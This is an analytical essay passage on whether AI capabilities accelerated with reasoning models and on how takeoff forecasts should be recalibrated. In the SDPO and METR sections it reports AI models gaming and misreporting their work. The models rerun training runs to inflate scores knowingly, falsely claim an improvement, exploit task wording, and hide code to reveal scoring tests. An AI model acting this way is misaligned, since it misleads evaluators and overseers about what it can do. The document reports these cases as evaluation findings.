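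The 90% range for the date of the ECI's bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, just before OpenAI released o1-preview that September. The early range is probably a result of the method rather than evidence against reasoning models as the cause. Epoch AI required the two segments to meet, so the bent line can't represent a sudden jump. In a later analysis, Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher and rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. A bent line fitted to a jump in September would therefore tend to put the bend several months too early. Ho and colleagues also warn that a real acceleration may be gradual, with no single start date.

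Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked their forecasts against later models, then extended the early part by one observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on all three, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its shape. Epoch also checked that the result did not depend on more frequent model releases, which can make records appear to improve faster.

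The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those where developers have concentrated their RL. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may be slower in work that needs judgment. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That month Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch's standard for its own employees. A takeoff model that applies the ECI's growth rate to all research skills may therefore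 overestimate progress in skills whose results are hardest to check, such as choosing a research direction.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the faster doublings is a one-time gain from raising RL and thinking budgets from a low base, since neither budget can grow faster than the total supply of compute for long. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, therefore predicted that growth would slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. It estimated that two years of faster doublings would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, and that this gain would last after growth slowed.

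A second possibility is that the rate of progress has risen permanently. RL gave developers new methods and training tasks to improve, and those improvements could continue after the initial increase in compute ends. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development, in which case the growth rate should keep rising. Finally, companies were completing larger pretraining runs around the same time, which could have raised the growth rate independently of reasoning models.

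| Explanation | What should happen to growth | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | Falls back towards the old rate | Slowdown starts when RL and thinking budgets stop outgrowing total compute |
| Lasting rise | Stays near the new rate | New RL methods keep producing gains at similar cost |
| AI speeds up research | Keeps increasing | Companies with the best internal AI pull ahead |
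| Larger pretraining runs | Follows pretraining compute | Models without reasoning also speed up |

Larger pretraining runs are the weakest of these explanations on their own. According to Epoch's data, gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, used less than a quarter of the original GPT-4's training compute. Its time horizon on METR's old tasks was 42 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for GPT-4. The biggest runs also didn't bring sudden leaps. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that greatly expanded RL and successful large training runs might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's was about two hours. Larger runs may still have contributed. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its data has no non-reasoning models for comparison after that date.

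### Mistaking a temporary gain for a trend

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and reasoning adds another factor of ten spread evenly over 18 months. During those 18 months, effective compute grows by 1 + 1/1.5 = 1.67 orders of magnitude a year, or about 46x. A forecaster who fits a line to that period and extends it will predict that growth continues at that rate, but actual growth will return to 10x a year.

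| Years after the gain ends | Actual growth | Forecast growth | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 46x | 4.6x |
| 2 | 100x | 2,200x | 22x |
| 3 | 1,000x | 100,000x | 100x |

After three years, the forecast is 100 times too high because the forecaster has in effect assumed that the original tenfold gain would repeat twice. A milestone that requires 100,000 times more effective compute would arrive after five years instead of three. If the faster rate is permanent and the forecaster dismisses it as temporary, the forecast will instead be 100 times too low.

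The error is also hard to notice early. Six months after the gain ends, actual effective compute is a third of an order of magnitude below the forecast, which is a gap of 3 to 5 ECI points at 9.2 to 15 points per order of magnitude. Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model extends about 3 points below its trend line and 5 above it, so a forecaster would need six months to a year of new models to see that growth had slowed.

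### Growth since RL neared the frontier

If the one-time explanation is right, growth should slow once RL becomes a large part of training. xAI said it had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord judged in October that other leading companies were close. GPT-5, released in August 2025 with an ECI of 150, is therefore a convenient starting point for testing this. A straight line fitted to the six record-setting reasoning models up to and including GPT-5 rises by 14 points a year. The table projects the old and new growth rates forward from GPT-5 and compares them with the actual results.

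| Growth after GPT-5 | June 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 155.4 | 157.1 |
| 8.3 points a year (all models before April 2024) | 157.0 | 159.2 |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models up to GPT-5) | 161.8 | 165.5 |
| Actual record | 162.5 | 166 |

The June record belongs to Claude Fable 5, and even the bottom of its 90% range, 159.3, is above the projection from either of the older rates. The September figure, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch had recalculated the index by then, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point, so GPT-6 Astra would score nearer 165 on the earlier scale. If anything, growth was faster in the later period. A line through the six records from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by 17 points a year, though six models over seven months are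 too few to establish that growth sped up.

This counts against a slowdown that began in 2025, but not against a later one. By Epoch's catch-up calculation, RL compute would reach the frontier between March and late 2026. If growth had fallen from 14 to 6 points a year in July 2026, the index would be only about 3 points below its trend by December, which is within the normal scatter. The prediction that growth will fully return to its old rate in 2027 has not yet been tested.

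Thinking budgets also kept rising, so the effect of RL has not been isolated. AISI found that models since November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks. Two comparisons suggest that recent progress depends heavily on these larger budgets. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version meant for quick replies, has 143.6. Extending the old non-reasoning trend to the same date gives 143.1, though the close match could be a coincidence because the Instant version may differ from GPT-5.5 in other ways. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon at only 43 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning, with a 95% interval from 10 minutes to 5 hours, assuming it would fail completely on three longer kinds of task.

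If much of the recent growth requires longer thinking, growth could slow when thinking becomes too expensive. That limit may not be close, since METR's time horizons grew almost as fast when an analyst capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost.

METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, is some evidence of a slowdown. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw little growth in it after GPT-4, a rapid rise as RL expanded, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon shows no such return. METR expects the two horizons to follow similar trends, and the difference may come from noise in the 50% estimates for the newest models.

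AI assistance can't explain much of the original break, because the AI of early 2024 could do little research, but it may matter more now. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public ECI records up to September show no clear upward bend, but METR's estimate concerns one company's internal work, and any speedup there would reach public models only after a delay.

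### What the choice does to forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, though without taking the exact measurement literally. The forecast had relied mostly on the long-run doubling time, with a small allowance for the faster recent one.

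The doubling time matters much more over longer periods. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it must double 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models from 2019) | Early 2030 |
| 131 days (models from 2023) | Autumn 2028 |
| 89 days (models from 2024) | Late 2027 |

The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon matters less. Starting from 5 hours instead of 12 moves the middle date about five months later, and starting from 66 hours moves it about eleven months earlier. The meaning of a one-year horizon is even less certain. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in one of its main collections are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, so reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.

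The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026, partly because of the faster trend. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that the forecasters switched to METR's new task suite and added results for three recent models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

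To separate these effects roughly, we can shorten each forecaster's original wait, counted from January 2026, in proportion to the doubling time.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder before the update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| After changing only the doubling time | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Published median after the update | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |

On this estimate, the faster doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of Kokotajlo's revision and two-thirds of Lifland's. The rest comes from the higher starting point and, for Kokotajlo, the lower requirement. The real model is more complicated, because compute growth changes and AI begins to speed up research. Still, the lower requirement was probably not the main cause of Kokotajlo's revision, because Lifland's date moved at least as far and the update mentions no change to Lifland's requirement.

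By August the project relied less on time horizons and more on coding speed-ups and revenue. It made its largest revision on 10 November 2026, when all its authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. At this milestone a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. It is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so forecast dates for the two are not directly comparable.

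The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate for Anthropic. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, the project had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues separate the effect of the faster current rate from that of further acceleration. When they extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, with no additional help from automation, they get July or September 2027, depending on how they treat parameter uncertainty. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7x estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of the revision therefore comes from accepting that progress is already much faster, and only a few months come from further feedback and the more capable AI that those simulations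 usually start with.

The forecast is sensitive to METR's estimate. Using the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives AI speed-ups of 1.2x and 2.4x. The forecasters also ran their model with a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, rising to 1.7x in November, and got later dates than with the November figure alone. If the true November figure were also 1.2x, AI's contribution would not have grown since May, and most of the case for moving the forecast to 2027 would be gone.

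## Whether calibrations from the pretraining era still apply

A forecaster calibrates a takeoff model by choosing parameter values that match past data, or expert judgement where there are no data, and assuming those values will hold over the forecast period. Davidson could estimate the returns to software research from past spending, but could only guess how much compute full automation would take.

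Reasoning models have outdated some of these parameter values, but better data can correct them. Other parameters no longer determine what they used to, so no single value is right for them.

| Parameter | How modellers set it | Does it still apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from ten times more pretraining | Families of ordinary models | Roughly | Better pretraining still improves a reasoning model |
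| Capability at a given training compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Needs correcting | RL and longer thinking raise it, by different amounts on different tasks |
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software | Has lost most of its meaning | The answer depends on how the modeller counts RL and thinking |
| Gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks | Four orders of magnitude (OOMs) | Probably too small | RL helps most with tasks that are easy to check |
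| Cost of running one AI worker | 10^16 FLOP per second | Needs correcting | The amount of thinking varies with the task |

### From training compute to task length

One forum analysis shows how quickly such a calibration can go out of date. It combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the same models, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes:

h ∝ C^0.694

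Here h is the time horizon and C is training compute. The exponent of 0.694 means that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a time horizon about 4.9 times as long. When the fit included only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the exponent fell to 0.509 and the factor to 3.2.

The author used the first slope to estimate that an AI would need about 10^35 FLOP of training to do tasks that take a person 100 years. The largest training runs of 2025 used a little over 10^26 FLOP. If that grew 4x a year, developers would reach 10^35 around 2040. METR's trend for models released since 2023 would reach 100-year tasks in 2031 if extended just as mechanically from 12-hour tasks in February 2026.

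The slope also combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms, because the models with more compute mostly came out later. The author noted that Qwen2 72B had about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but a much longer horizon. If training compute grew 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, compute took 20 months to grow tenfold, and software efficiency grew about sixfold in that time. The fivefold increase in task length would then have come with a 62-fold increase in effective compute, so task length grew about 2.4x for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A modeller who applied the fivefold figure to effective compute would count the effect of better algorithms twice.

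The Llama comparison by Ho and colleagues holds the algorithms fixed within each generation. They also fitted a conversion from capability to time horizon:

h = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability, which corresponds to models completing tasks 4.2 times longer. Taken separately, the Llama generations give factors from 2.8 to 5.5. This estimate isn't fully independent of reasoning models, because some were used to convert capability units into task length. The two methods suggest that ten times more pretraining compute lets models complete tasks roughly two to six times longer, which is a wide range even before accounting for RL.

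The line relating training compute to time horizon has shifted upward, and this shift is much clearer than any change in its slope. Starting from GPT-4's five-minute horizon, the forum slope predicts a horizon of under two minutes for gpt-oss-120b, which used less than a quarter of the training compute, but METR measured 42 minutes. The slope also predicts slower growth than METR found. With training compute growing 4x a year, it implies that horizons grow 2.6x a year, compared with METR's 6.9x for models since 2023. Compute would have to grow about 16x a year to produce that on its own.

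The author later said the data were no longer relevant. METR's measured time horizons had grown faster since chain-of-thought models appeared, and Epoch AI had no accurate training compute figures for recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The remaining options were the old GPT models, which predate large-scale RL, and open models, which have better compute estimates but which the author hadn't tried.

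### What open reasoning models show

In a much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since fitted capability to compute in open models. They used about 5,000 existing sets of scores and tested 2,400 more models, including the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute fitted these scores well.

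They then fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The main exception was MATH level 5, where more of the newer models scored above the curve. Instruction-following scores also shifted, but less. For models released up to March 2026, the old curves still held on most benchmarks, but the best maths scores had risen, mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

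| Estimated top score for a 13-billion-parameter model | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues used scores the four stable benchmarks as multiple choice, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a reasoning model has no chance to think before it answers. On the two benchmarks that shifted, the model writes its answer out. The four stable results are therefore weak evidence that the old relationship between compute and capability still holds outside mathematics.

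GPQA is one of the four stable benchmarks, but Ho and Berg found that on its hardest subset, reasoning helped o1 about as much as nine times more pretraining compute would have. The study is therefore good evidence that pretraining compute still predicts what a model can do without reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the systems that would automate research.

Its compute axis also counts only pretraining, so extra RL raises the curve instead of moving a model along it. A modeller who wants RL compute as a separate input needs a second relationship. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) fits one for artificial logic problems:

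T = a × D^γ

T is the RL training needed to learn problems of reasoning depth D. For problems whose rules contain quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", the exponent γ was 2.60 when T counted training steps and 3.12 when it counted operations. Doubling the depth therefore takes 6 times as many steps but almost 9 times as much compute. Compute grows faster partly because deeper problems have longer prompts and answers. Depth in a logic puzzle isn't the same as human working time, so γ can't replace the forum's 0.694. But the two values of γ show that a calibration for RL depends on whether the modeller counts steps or operations, a distinction that matters much less when every training example has the same length.

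### The compute needed for full automation

Davidson's thresholds of 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them assume 2020 software, so a modeller has to convert today's training runs into 2020 terms to see how far they are from the thresholds. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP. Its 2020 equivalent depends on whether software efficiency kept growing 3x a year, as it did in pretraining, or has grown 10x a year since 2023, Epoch AI's best guess when it includes post-training.

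| | 3x a year since 2020 | 3x a year to 2023, then 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency relative to 2020 | 730 | 27,000 |
| Effective compute in 2020 terms | 10^29.9 | 10^31.4 |
| OOMs left to 20% of tasks | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| OOMs left to all tasks | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Years to all tasks with no speed-up from AI | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Choosing the faster software rate halves the remaining time, though the chips and models are the same in both columns. Nobody can settle the question by training a model with 10^36 FLOP using 2020 methods, because there isn't enough text to train it on. The 10^36 figure can still stand for "several orders of magnitude from here", but it can't be used as a measurable threshold.

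The AI Futures Project used time horizons instead of Davidson's number to set the requirement for its Automated Coder. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the main weaknesses of this method are that people disagree widely about the horizon required and that the shape of the trend in horizons against effective compute is very hard to determine.

Lifland expects each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before. One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. Lifland also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. In the accelerating version of the original AI 2027 model, each doubling took 90% as much as the last, a value Lifland calls crude. Lifland now puts the chance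 of some acceleration at about 90% but considers a wide range of strengths possible.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons currently double every 131 days, the next doubling takes 0.36 OOMs. Starting from 12 hours, the remaining requirement in OOMs is:

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes the same | Each takes 1% less | Each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
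| 100 working years | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

At tenfold growth a year, these waits are about two to five years. A modeller can't determine from past horizons which row is right. Past horizons are also little help in choosing a column, since a 1% reduction per doubling is very hard to detect in a short series.

### The cost of running a model relative to training it

The old calculation of AI copies needs two corrections, which work in opposite directions. Without them, a model pretrained on D tokens in t seconds yields 3D/(t × r) copies on its training chips, where r is the number of tokens per second that replaces one person. If RL uses ρ times as much compute as pretraining, and the company finishes both in the same total time, it needs 1 + ρ times as many chips:

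copies = 3D × (1 + ρ) / (t × r)

In the earlier example based on DeepSeek-V3, using as much compute for RL as for pretraining doubles the number of copies from about 510,000 to about a million. But thinking also raises r. Epoch AI found that extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times more tokens on its benchmarks. If each copy writes 15 times more tokens, the million copies fall to about 70,000.

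The old calculation therefore keeps its structure, but r has to be measured on the work the AI will do. Calibrating r on chatbot use will overestimate the number of workers, and calibrating it on the hardest mathematics problems will underestimate it. The relevant model may not be the largest one, since a smaller model that thinks for longer may do some research tasks more cheaply.

### Checkable and open-ended work

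RL works best where a program can check the answers, so a relationship between compute and capability fitted on mathematics and code may overstate progress in open-ended research. But Epoch AI points out that o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. OpenAI also developed general methods for hard-to-verify tasks in its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI expected the benefits of reasoning to spread, but to stay largest where answers are easy to check.

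A takeoff model can greatly overstate the speed-up in research if the gains from reasoning spread to only some tasks. Suppose reasoning adds one OOM of effective compute. With Davidson's numbers, AI can then do another 20% of tasks, but if only half of those tasks benefit, it can do only another 10%. Near full automation, that error has a large effect. By Davidson's lower estimate, automating a share x of research tasks makes research 1/(1 − x) times faster, which is five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. A modeller who put the share at 90% when it was 80% would therefore double the speed-up.

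Epoch AI tested one kind of open-ended research directly in October 2026. It asked AI agents running on two models to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

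On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. It also made training much slower, so the figure fell to 15% at equal wall-clock time. The method seemed to come from copying older ones. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the model claimed one. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results.

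Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match the method's performance. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and implementing them are both bottlenecks.

This is one task, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. An older test is consistent with that. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from leading conferences, removed the proposed methods and asked agents to beat the human baselines. An agent running GPT-5 did so in only 1 of 15 runs, though one run surpassed the published solution of a paper that its conference had highlighted. Calibrating to the average of many runs would give a very different result from calibrating to the best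 of them.

There is also evidence of AI doing better than this:

- *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI system made a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task called the result "legit".
- According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's model managed this from a fairly vague prompt.
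- *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Claude Fable 5 with the best result at training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. As the title says, it also exploited the wording of the task.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, too, the best model needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert.

Epoch's SDPO test failed even though it had a numerical score, so a score alone doesn't explain the successes. The SDPO experiments were slow, expensive and noisy, while an agent can time a piece of GPU code thousands of times. The successes also mostly improved or applied known methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts the faster GPU code with deeper advances such as Muon, a training algorithm that people developed in 2024 and that cut the time of a standard small training run by 21%. A takeoff model could therefore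 group research tasks by how much time and money a reliable check takes, and give each group its own curve. Progress on tasks that are quick and inexpensive to check would be weak evidence about when AI will be able to make an advance like Muon.

### Coding speed-up and revenue as anchors

By mid-2026, cheating by models was a further problem for the time-horizon anchor. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it.

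In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. The one it trusts most is coding speed-up, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work because of AI. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the part that AI contributes:

months = d × log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u_now − 1))

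Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x now (u_now), a speed-up of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone (u_AC), and a doubling time of five months (d). The speed-up minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would be reached in May 2028.

| Speed-up now | Speed-up required | Doubling time | Months to an Automated Coder |
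|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 |

Each alternative value has some basis. The requirement is 32x in the project's full model, though the forecasters think this is a little high. METR found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Taken literally, these reports imply a doubling time of two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because the survey came just after an unusually capable model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

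The choice of threshold affects the forecast much less with speed-ups than with time horizons. Raising the required speed-up from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, while raising the required time horizon from 1 to 100 working years adds almost two and a half years if the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days.

Using speed-up also avoids several problems with the compute map. It doesn't require knowing a company's training compute or how to convert between RL, pretraining and thinking compute. Speed-up is measured on real work with real token budgets, including parts of programming that no test can score.

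But the starting value is hard to measure. In the AXRP interview, Filan and Lifland discuss how METR has struggled to run controlled experiments now that programmers don't want to work without AI. Self-reports are easier to collect, and a constant bias in them would distort the estimated growth rate less than the starting value. However, if people become more enthusiastic as the tools improve, the estimated growth rate will also be too high.

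The trend may also include the temporary gain that distorts other recent growth rates. A company can speed up its programmers by giving them better models or letting each use more tokens. The Decoder reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. If chips became scarce after a year and the doubling time rose from 5 months to 10, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become about 30.

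Coding is relatively easy to check, so an accurate forecast of the Automated Coder doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of automated research. The simple formula doesn't cover the later stages of takeoff, so the project returns to its full model for those. In the full model, the speed-up only determines the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the later stages still depend on the effective-compute scale.

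The second new anchor is the yearly revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. If that were 30 times today's revenue, for example, the company would reach it after another 22 index points, or about 18 months at the current 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between 5x and 7x a year, which would lengthen the wait to 21 to 25 months.

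Companies publish revenue, and customers pay for open-ended work as well as for code. Revenue also reflects cost, because few customers will buy a capability that is more expensive than hiring a person. But revenue rises when a company moves chips from research to serving customers, and falls when competition forces prices down, even if capability has not changed. A reasoning model that needs more tokens for the same job may also earn more from it. The index combines scores from different thinking budgets, and this problem carries over to the forecasts because the forecasters link revenue to the index.

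Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because Kokotajlo chose the uncertain inputs for all three forecasts and each extrapolates growth from the same few years, when companies were rapidly increasing both RL and inference-time thinking.
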